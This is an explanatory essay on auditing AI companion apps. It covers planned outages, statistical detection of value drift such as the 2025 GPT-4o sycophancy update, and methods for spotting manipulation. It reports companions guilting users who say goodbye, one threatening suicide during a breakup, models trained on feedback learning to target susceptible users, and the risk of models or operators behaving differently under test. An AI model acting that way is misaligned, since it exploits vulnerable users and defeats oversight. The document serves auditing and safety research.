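Companions can do harm without any breakdown. For example, when a user types "goodnight", a companion might reply that the evenings are lonely without her, and she might stay another 20 minutes. The reply arrives promptly, the software retrieves the right memories, and she renews her subscription at the end of the month. An operator that judges its product by time spent would count this as a success, and the user may take the reply for affection. An overseer who waits for a breakdown could wait indefinitely, because a companion can manipulate people while the software works properly.

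Alleblas and Hofbauer make a comparable point about energy. They call fossil-fuel systems "broken" because of the damage these systems do, even though they deliver power reliably and are extremely resilient. We can only detect that kind of brokenness by examining what a system does while it is running.

A company could also misuse private conversations without causing a visible breakdown, because it could copy or sell every chat on its servers without changing a reply. Outsiders learned of Character.AI's plan to auction its archive because the company was in bankruptcy court, while its chatbots kept working as before.

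Disasters sometimes reveal the harm a working system does, as with the suicides that led families to sue Character.AI.

### Who pays for the lesson

When a companion fails, the users who depend on it most lose the most, while much of the benefit from what the failure reveals goes to regulators and future customers. Parents who bought a Moxie robot learned how much it depended on its maker's servers too late to do much about it.

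Outsiders can't learn very much from a breakdown unless somebody keeps records while the service is working. Investigators have made flying safer by studying crashes, but aircraft carry flight recorders that are already running when something goes wrong, and investigators have the legal power to examine them. If a companion's operator overwrites the old instructions and deletes the old model with each update, there will be much less to investigate.

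Breakdowns also become rarer as engineers improve a system. Alleblas and Hofbauer discuss Henke and Sims's work on how infrastructure becomes resilient. When operators anticipate and absorb disruptions, life carries on as usual and nobody has to reconsider the system's basic assumptions. So a well-run companion service would give outsiders few chances to learn about it, even as more people came to rely on it.

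### Google's planned outages

Google's engineers ran into this problem with Chubby, an internal lock service. A lock records which program may use or change something at a given moment, so that programs on different computers don't interfere with each other. Google ran copies of Chubby's global version in different regions, and it failed so rarely that teams built other Google services as if it would never fail. When it did go down, those services went down too, and many of the failures were visible to the public.

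The engineers' solution was to make Chubby less reliable on purpose. They set a target for its availability, the share of time it is usable. If no real failure has brought availability below the target in a quarter, they take the service down for a while. Any program that can't work without Chubby then fails soon after somebody adds the dependency, when the problem is easier to fix.

Google publishes an availability target of 99.95% for a different service, Compute Engine. Over a 90-day quarter, or 129,600 minutes, that target allows about 65 minutes of downtime. If a service with that target had been down for only five minutes by near the end of the quarter, its engineers could switch it off for about an hour and still meet the target.

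Google generally advises "Don't overachieve", because users rely on the performance they get, whatever the company has promised. It also suggests slowing some requests down to discourage over-dependence. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a broader practice of having engineers break the company's systems to see how they fail, which sometimes uncovers weaknesses or hidden dependencies. In the same chapter, Google reassures engineers dealing with an emergency that typically "no one is in physical danger".

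### Switching off someone's companion

That reassurance wouldn't hold for a companion service, because some of its users are lonely or suicidal. The owner of a program that fails during a Chubby outage can rewrite it to cope next time, but a person who finds a companion gone may have nobody else to call and can't quickly make a close friend. The operator also might not learn how the person coped, because it normally hears from users through the companion and can't tell from their silence whether they are in despair or just busy.

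Google also had a standard for unreasonable dependence, since no service should need Chubby to exceed its reliability target. There is no such standard for people's reliance on AI companions. A housebound widower who talks to one every evening may be relying on it sensibly.

An outage may not make anyone less dependent either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to repair it. A companion that vanishes and then returns might leave some users more anxious to hold on to it.

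An operator that wanted to try planned outages anyway would have to settle at least four things.

Consent is the hardest problem. The services that failed with Chubby belonged to Google, which could set rules for all of them. A clause in a companion's terms of service wouldn't give its operator comparable authority over users, because so few people read the terms. If the operator asked each user directly, the most dependent would probably refuse, as they would in a removal trial. It should ask anyway and accept weaker evidence. Interrupting the service to see how people react to losing a companion is an experiment on them, even if the interruption is short, happens at four in the morning and seems harmless. Companies already interrupt their services for maintenance without asking anyone, but they do so for a different purpose.

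Warning users in advance makes the test less realistic, since a real failure may come without notice. But much of the benefit to users comes from preparing. A user who knows the companion will be unavailable on Thursday and arranges to see her sister has found a backup. The warning should come from the company in plain language, because a model playing a devoted partner might well generate a tearful goodbye.

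How long a planned outage should last depends on what the operator wants to learn. An hour is long enough to check whether people can still open their saved conversations or whether the link to a helpline works when the main service is down. Lasting effects would take weeks to show, and nobody should impose an outage that long on people they haven't screened.

Support during a shutdown has to run on a separate system. Users would need a way to reach a human being and a button that immediately brought the companion back. The number of people who pressed it would be useful evidence. The operator should exclude people in crisis from the shutdown.

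Some milder outages already exist, such as Xingye's nightly closure for minors. Researchers could study how these users sleep and whom they turn to while the app is closed, without arranging a new outage.

Surprise outages for real users look very hard to justify, and an operator can get much of the technical benefit of Google's method without them. It could switch off the memory store for staff test accounts, then check whether the companion reports the missing memory or generates a false shared past. It could also cut off a supplier for those accounts. If the safety filter and the helpline message both disappeared, the engineers would have found a hidden dependency before any user in danger ran into it.

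### Which problems to wait for

Overseers learn the most from breakdowns when people stop getting something they want, and much less when people keep getting something they would object to if they knew about it. Continuous inspection can cover the second kind of problem, but inspectors mostly look for problems they have already thought of, while a breakdown can expose one that nobody expected. Overseers should therefore study the failures that do happen, without relying on them to reveal problems.

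| Problem | What people can learn from a breakdown | What still needs inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The companion depends on one company's survival | A great deal, but too late for its current users | The company's finances and its plans for closing |
| The service can't run without a certain supplier | That something essential has failed, and sometimes whose fault it is | Suppliers that haven't failed yet |
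| Saved conversations don't bring a companion back | A great deal, once people try to move | Whether exports work while the old service is still running |
| Users are strongly attached | That some of them are, mainly those who speak up | Whether the attachment harms them, and how quieter users are doing |
| The companion's values change slowly | Almost nothing | Replies to the same messages over a long period |
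| The companion manipulates people | Little, unless it ends in a tragedy or a lawsuit | Ordinary conversations in which nothing seems wrong |
| The company misuses private chats | Little, unless a court or a leak exposes it | Who can read, copy or sell the records |

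## How can an unannounced change in a companion's values be detected?

Value drift is a change over time in what a system's replies encourage, tolerate or discourage. For example, a companion that used to suggest ringing a friend after a bad day might start suggesting staying in and talking to it instead. Users will struggle to notice this because they rarely send the same message twice and don't keep old replies to compare. An auditor can send the same messages every month and save all the replies. The right comparison depends on the source of the drift.

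### Between versions, within a conversation and over months

Drift between versions happens when an operator changes the model, the instructions or a filter, and the replies change for everyone at once. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large example in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had one model play a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and let it talk to ChatGPT for 20 turns. They graded harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October 2025 they tested ChatGPT-5 with 14 opening messages that an earlier benchmark had used in August, under the same model name in OpenAI's API. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. The model name ended in "latest", and a provider can point such a name at a newer version without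 changing the name.

As that case shows, drift can be an improvement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies by release date and finds no trend towards more sycophancy. But the industry average could stay flat even if one company's product changed a great deal.

Drift can also happen within one long conversation, with no change to the system. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to hold conversations of up to 15 turns with three open-weight models. The models kept roughly to their usual manner when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, a user who was withdrawing from other people told a model they would never talk to anyone else again, and it replied, "I will be with you forever". Instructing a model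 to keep its distance may not prevent drift. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes 100-turn conversations in which three models gradually became warmer and more human-like, despite being told to be cold.

Over months, a user and a companion can change each other. The companion stores notes from the user's messages, the notes shape its replies, and the replies affect what the user believes and writes next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations with chatbots. The users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, while the chatbots' influence on the users lasted longer. The strongest influence was from the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. These 19 cases were severe, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

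An auditor can separate these kinds of drift by changing one thing at a time. Suppose Theo, the companion in the earlier example, has begun to discourage Nadia from seeing her sister. The auditor sends the same message in Nadia's long-running conversation, in a new conversation on her account, and from a new account. If only the long-running conversation produces discouraging replies, the cause is probably in that conversation. If the new conversation on her account produces them too, but the new account doesn't, the memory store is the likely cause. If all three produce them, and replies saved last year from a new account were not discouraging, the operator has probably changed the system.

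### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of drift between versions is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fairly frank account of it.

OpenAI trains an updated model partly by having it write replies to prompts, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

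Most of the evidence before release was favourable. The offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

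The warnings came from expert testers who talked with the model before launch. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured either. The company had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the good numbers, and it chose to launch.

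OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The company had expected a subtle change and didn't actively announce it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

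Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people personalise ChatGPT more.

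I'd put the central mistake down to measuring the same thing twice.

OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model, then used thumbs-up ratings from A/B tests to help decide whether it was good. If people tend to reward flattery, such a test will favour a flattering model. OpenAI caught the fault within days because it was large, but a change of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed for months.

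### From a probe set to a score

Detecting a smaller change requires a probe set, a fixed collection of test conversations that an auditor runs repeatedly. To check whether a companion has started to discourage people from seeing their friends, the auditor might include the probe, "Everyone's going out on Friday but I'd rather stay in and talk to you." Other probes would involve a sister's birthday, an invitation from a colleague or a quarrel with a flatmate.

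Auditors can build on existing tests. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, has a category for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) offers 100 prompts, with 18 for each of five risks, including social isolation, and ten ordinary technical questions as controls. Its prompts call for a single reply, so they can't detect drift within a conversation. To detect that, an auditor needs scripts that run for 20 or 50 turns before the probe. Those turns should stay emotional to the end, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's manner depends mostly on the latest message. A practical question at the end of a sad conversation might return the companion to normal just as the auditor measures it.

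The auditor should send the probes through the app that people use, because the developers' interface can give different results. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the developers' interface as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred people to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Testing through the app takes more work. In that study, research assistants had to copy every message across by hand.

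Whether a test detects drift can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, created drift of known strength by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models can reason in writing before it answers. When it did, a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful seemed no more self-interested than a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the first copy gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. An operator that turned off reasoning to save money could bring out drift that earlier tests, run with reasoning on, had missed.

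Because the software picks each word partly at random, the auditor sends every probe several times. A person or another model then scores the replies, preferably on a narrow question such as "Does this reply discourage the user from seeing friends?" Broad scores can hide a change. On one scale in *CompanionBench* (2026), a reply can get the lowest mark either for fostering dependence or for a cold, bureaucratic refusal, so a companion could switch from cold refusals to fostering dependence without its score changing. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits hardly changed, although the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

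Finally, the auditor needs a baseline, a large set of replies from before the change. Splitting the baseline in two and comparing the halves is a useful check, because both come from the same version and any difference between them is noise. Kaplan ran this check on 40 combinations of model and settings, and the self-interest test gave a false positive in two of them, the number expected at the 5% level.

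### How many replies it takes

Suppose that 5% of the old version's replies discourage seeing friends, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 8%. Two choices determine the number of replies. The significance level is the chance of reporting a change when there isn't one, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, often 80%. With *p*₁ for the old rate and *p*₂ for the new one, the number of replies needed from each version is roughly:

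*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 replies per version. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,060. Smaller changes take many more replies to detect, and a rise from 5% to 6.5% would take about 3,800 per version.

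The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, but replies to the same prompt are correlated. An auditor who sends the message about Friday night a thousand times will learn precisely how the companion handles that message, but very little about how it handles birthdays. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 1,060 replies become about 3,070. Rewording a prompt doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the similarity between the answers made the variance up to three times as large.

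Writing more prompts is therefore better than repeating the same ones. The auditor should put the same prompts to both versions and compare the replies prompt by prompt, so that a question that always gets worrying replies isn't mistaken for a change. With 30 questions per trait, Kaplan could detect shifts of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, and of roughly 6 to 11 points in less consistent models.

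As Kaplan points out, a grader that makes the same mistakes on both versions won't make an unchanged companion look changed. It can still make a real change look smaller. If it misses three in ten discouraging replies, a rise from 5% to 8% would look like a rise from 3.5% to 5.6%, and detecting it would take about 1,540 independent replies instead of 1,060.

### When to raise the alarm

An auditor who tests every week at the 5% level should expect 52 × 0.05, or 2.6, false alarms a year even if nothing changes. About half of them would be false reports of improvement. If the weekly tests were independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm would be 7%. Tracking ten behaviours would raise the expected number to 26 a year, and the operator would soon start ignoring the auditor's reports.

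The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then uses a threshold of about 0.1%, which reduces the expected number of false alarms to one in 20 years. But keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 2,320 independent replies per version. A method that needs fewer replies is to collect a fresh sample after any alarm at the original 5% threshold, and to report a change only if the fresh sample also shows it. This will miss some real changes, because they have to show up in both samples.

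The auditor should also keep comparing new replies with the original baseline. The companion described earlier challenges 40% of rash plans, and that rate falls by one percentage point with every monthly update. Telling 40% from 39% takes about 37,000 replies per version, so an auditor who compares each month only with the last will almost certainly miss the change. After six months the rate is 34%, which about 1,000 replies per version can distinguish from the original 40%. The baseline sample should be larger than the weekly ones, because an unrepresentative baseline could set off false alarms for months.

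A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed to detect small changes that persist. Each week the auditor takes the observed rate, subtracts the baseline and a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With a baseline of 5% and an allowance of one point, weekly rates of 7%, 6%, 8% and 7% would add 1, 0, 2 and 1. The total would reach an alarm threshold of 4 in the fourth week, although no single week looks alarming. The auditor can set the threshold by running the chart on simulated data that contain no change.

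### Is the service still running the same model?

Probe sets are expensive to run every day. A cheaper test asks only whether the model has changed, without asking how.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a service's replies, position by position, with those from the official copy of the model it claimed to run. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the two models probably differ. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often a gap that large appears. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test usually detected compressed or otherwise altered models. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the version Meta had released.

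Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made this kind of monitoring very cheap. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next fragment of text. These probabilities carry much more information than the fragment the model picks, so the researchers could send the single letter "x" and look at one fragment of the reply. They tested 189 model services this way every hour for more than four months, at a cost of about 14 cents a year each. They raised an alarm when the difference between one day's readings and the next day's exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

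The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it is poorly suited to detecting slow drift because it compares neighbouring days. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace reported the figures the method requires.

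A provider might also switch models for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance once a provider redirected 20% of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does better by first adjusting for settings that vary among honest providers, then counting the replies that remain improbable for the claimed model. When a tenth of 200 requests were redirected, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the switch in 13 of 16 set-ups. It flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time. In one set-up, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it detected nothing. It also requires a copy of the claimed model, so an outsider couldn't use it on GPT-4o or on a companion company's private model.

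*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that seems better suited to companion apps because it requires only the text of the replies. When asked for a random number, each model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so a collection of one-word answers can serve as a fingerprint.

None of these tests measures values. An operator can make a companion possessive by rewriting one line of its instructions while the model stays the same, and a new model may treat users exactly as the old one did. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their test as a first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. An auditor could run the full probe set whenever the alarm went off, and also on a regular schedule to catch changes the alarm missed.

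### Measuring character inside the model

A researcher with access to the model can measure its character without relying only on its replies. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To measure a trait such as excessive validation, the researcher instructs the model to show the trait and then to avoid it. She averages the activations for each set of replies and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a persona vector, the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. She can then check how far the activations for any new reply lie in that direction.

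Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 and used them to detect changes in a model's character after further training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits. Several matter for companions, including excessive validation and enmeshment, a closeness that leaves two people too little independence from each other.

Lu and colleagues built a related measure, the "Assistant Axis", from 275 characters such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. It runs from the average of these characters to the model's ordinary helpful manner. The further a model had moved from that manner, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the researchers limited how far the model's activations could move from that manner, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60%, with no loss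 of ability on standard tests.

A companion complicates this measure because the operator wants it to play a character. Theo may be far from the ordinary assistant even when he is working as intended. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, so distance alone doesn't show whether a character is kind. An auditor would have to record a particular companion's normal position and watch for movement away from it.

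Internal readings can also raise false alarms. In Kaplan's experiments, the readings showed the effect of harmful training well before the reasoning model's answers did. But training on correct advice alone, which didn't make the model's behaviour worse, shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift that harmful content added. Kaplan calls the readings sensitive but not specific, and recommends comparing them with those of a model that has had the same amount of harmless training. An operator could do this easily, but outsiders can't do it for a closed model unless the operator gives them access.

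### Every user's companion is different

A probe set sent from a new account tests a version of the companion that few people have, because most regular users' companions have stored many personal notes about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles made several models, but not all, more inclined to agree with the user. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the effect of memory but suspect that it makes delusions worse.

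An auditor can partly deal with this by creating test accounts with scripted histories, such as a lonely student, a recent widower and someone with a busy social life, and restoring the same histories before every round. Volunteers could run probes on their own accounts, which would be more realistic. But the companion might remember the probes and keep asking the volunteer about invented details, such as a flatmate who doesn't exist.

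### When the companion or its operator recognises the test

A model may respond differently to questions that look like tests. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't include a model that deliberately hides its drift.

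Operators can recognise tests too, and could send an auditor's messages to a better-behaved version of the companion. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Auditors can also keep their questions secret and replace some each year, provided they run the old and new ones side by side for a few rounds. Otherwise they won't know whether the companion has changed or the questions have become harder.

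### Graders and raters can change as well

Many auditors use a commercial model to score replies, and its owner may update it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as the grader. In May 2026 the grader had a strong effect on the behaviour under study. In June the researchers repeated the experiment with the same procedure and dated model name, and the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They plausibly attribute the change to a silent update, but an undetected technical fault could also produce eight exact zeros.

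The safest grader is an open-weight model that the auditor downloads and never changes. Auditors should also save every reply, as Kaplan recommends, so that a new grader can score the old and new replies together.

Human raters have the opposite problem, since nobody can keep a copy of them from last year. They also disagree. The two human graders' scores in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correlated at only 0.41 across the eight behaviours. If raters use chatbots themselves, their idea of a normal reply may also change as the product changes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot changed how people felt about talking to other people. It didn't study raters, but someone used to constant praise could well stop marking it as excessive.

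Auditors can check whether raters' standards have changed by mixing old replies into each new batch without telling the raters which are which. If raters marked a reply as possessive in 2026 but mark the same reply as friendly in 2028, their standards have changed, and auditors can correct the new scores before drawing any conclusion about the companion.

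## How can manipulation be detected when each message looks harmless?

A probe set works best when a bad reply looks bad by itself. A grader can easily flag "You don't need your friends when you have me." But a companion can also draw someone away from their friends through replies that a kind person might send. To detect that kind of influence, an auditor has to define manipulation and then examine multiple replies together.

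### Persuasion, warmth and manipulation

To manipulate someone is to influence them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, for example by inducing guilt or fear of loss. Persuasion gives the person reasons to weigh. If Theo points out that Nadia has slept badly all week and might want an early night, she can check the claim and disagree with it. Ordinary warmth, such as "I enjoyed hearing about your day", may affect what she does but doesn't press her to do anything. If she says goodnight and Theo replies that he will lie awake missing her, she may feel guilty and stay, though he has given her no good reason to.

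A rough test for manipulation is to imagine telling the user why the app sent the message. "You look tired" would still be worth considering after the explanation, but a plea to stay would lose much of its force once the user knew that the app produces one whenever people try to leave.

The definition is about how a companion influences someone, so an auditor can apply it without proving that the model intended anything, although a legal ban may set a different test. The result doesn't matter either, so a companion that used guilt to get someone to see a doctor would still have manipulated them, even if the visit was good for them.

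*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A young woman asked her Replika companion whether she would die alone with her cats. It told her that she would meet plenty of cool people, "and you have me". She said this changed how she saw the companion, from a tool to something more like a person. When she later said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should, and added, "But until then, you always have me."

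Both replies encouraged her to meet people, which suggests warmth. Both also led her back to the app, and "always" was a promise that only the operator could keep. A grader could reasonably pass either reply. To decide whether they were part of a manipulative pattern, we would need to know how the companion replied on other nights, and whether the operator had trained or instructed it to keep offering itself as an alternative to meeting people.

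### Answering a goodbye

Clearer cases appear when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps at that moment. In 200 conversations on each app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers coded the companions' replies.

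Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The researchers' headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth suggested that leaving would hurt the companion. In 13% of them, the companion wrote as if restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

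The audit shows what a new user might see after a very short chat, but it doesn't show that the operators wanted these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character that someone wrote as a jealous lover may have been playing that part. Only 11.5% of real conversations from Flourish included a farewell, but the share was much higher in long conversations, so the most engaged users are probably the most exposed to these tactics.

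De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person one of six replies. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics, which included guilt and restraint, averaged 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

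The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting by making them curious, while the others provoked some people into answering back. People weren't staying out of enjoyment. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, people said again that they were leaving, and many of them were just being polite. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

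In a last experiment, another 1,137 adults read one of the farewells and rated the company behind it. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app, warn others and hold the company liable. The "one more thing" reply did no worse than a neutral goodbye on any of these measures, though readers rated it as more manipulative. So an operator that removed only the tactics people complained about could keep the most effective one. But the experiments measured a minute or two of extra chat with a stranger, and they don't show what such replies do over a year.

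### Companions that resist being left

Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion on Character.AI threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. Another woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after a quarrel. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. When a man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

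The researchers use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for features that exploit the human impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The term covers behaviour that a goodbye audit would miss, such as ending almost every reply with another question. But the participants chose which excerpts to share, so the study can't show how common these patterns are. Interviews also can't establish that a company planned them. For example, the companion who threatened suicide was a user-made character taken from a book in which he had a mental illness, and the woman hadn't known the book when she started talking to him.

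### Where the behaviour might come from

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* traces behaviour like this to possible causes. It discusses four traits at length, including "high attachment anxiety" (jealousy, neediness and hostile responses when a user has other things to do) and a tendency to make users feel protective. The links below are hypotheses the researchers propose for testing.

| Behaviour | Possible cause in training | Possible cause in design | Possible cause in the business model |
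| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jealousy and neediness | Jealous partners in fiction and online forums; rewards for engagement | Characters meant to be believable, including insecure ones that users choose | Income that depends on engagement |
| Displays of fear or suffering | Rewards for engagement | Human-like vulnerability meant to make a character believable | Profit from users' wish to protect the companion |
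| Constant agreement or affection | Ratings that favour agreeable replies | A decision to make the companion always affectionate, as with the chatbot XiaoIce | Engagement targets that flattery helps to meet |

An auditor can test some of these explanations from outside by checking whether a plain character on the same app also pleads with people to stay. If it does, the cause is more likely to be the model or the operator's instructions than a jealous persona. The operator could also compare the model's replies before and after fine-tuning. Flourish sold no premium features at the time, so its clean result fits the business explanation, but this is weak evidence because Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways.

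### How a model can learn whom to manipulate

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody planned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open-weight models on ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still advising the rest appropriately.

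This follows from how the model was scored. A model that encouraged everybody would lose the approval of 98% of users, and one that encouraged nobody would lose the approval of the other 2%. A model scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart, and this one did so using details of the users' backgrounds.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't distinguish the targeted model from the original. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a travel-booking task it led to subtler behavior. The model stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had gone through and began talking users out of booking at all.

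An audit with a few typical test accounts could easily miss this targeting. If 2% of users are susceptible and an auditor models ten accounts on users picked at random, there is an 82% chance that none will be susceptible. She would need 149 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one. It takes less work to create pairs of accounts with the same history, except that one user in each pair seems lonely and easily led, and then send identical messages from both. But she has to guess which details matter, and the model may respond to others. In the experiments, the targeting persisted even when the researchers didn't tell the model that the susceptible users were gullible.

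These users were simulated, their conversations lasted one or two turns, and the models were small and are now old. But real ratings contain part of the same incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, looking for potential disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs, often statements of regret, that users had acted against their own values. A company that trained on the ratings would miss regret that came later or that users kept to themselves.

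### A month of kind messages

Suppose that Nadia mentions seeing other people nine times in one month. Here are five of those occasions:

- On the 2nd, she is tired and colleagues have invited her for drinks. Theo replies that she has earned a quiet evening.
- On the 7th, her sister cancels lunch. Theo sympathises and suggests that they spend the afternoon talking instead.
- On the 12th, she thinks of ringing an old friend. Theo offers to help her work out what to say, and they are still chatting at midnight.
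- On the 19th, she is getting ready for a party. Theo tells her to have fun, and mentions how much calmer she seems on the nights they talk.
- On the 26th, a friend invites her to a birthday dinner. Theo recalls that big groups wear her out and asks what she would enjoy more.

A friend could have sent any of these replies. The one about the birthday dinner is accurate, because Nadia did once say that big groups wear her out. A grader who saw only that reply would probably call it considerate. But all nine replies lean towards spending time with Theo, and by the end of the month Nadia has stopped accepting invitations.

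A stricter message filter wouldn't solve this, because it would also flag thousands of harmless replies to tired people. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) makes a similar criticism of content rules, which treat harm as a property of particular outputs even though harm can build up over weeks and months.

Counting how often a companion's replies favour itself is more informative than judging each message alone. If a companion was equally likely to lean either way, it would favour itself on all nine occasions in about one month out of 512. Among a million users with nine such occasions each, about 1,950 would have a month like Nadia's by chance, so her month alone doesn't establish manipulation. She may also mention invitations mainly when she hopes to get out of them, in which case a sympathetic companion would often agree. An auditor would need to see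 the companion's replies to many users, and a different companion's replies to the same messages.

### Scoring a whole relationship

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied chat histories that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as deferring to the companion's emotional judgement, and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people annotated each history. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of those messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories.

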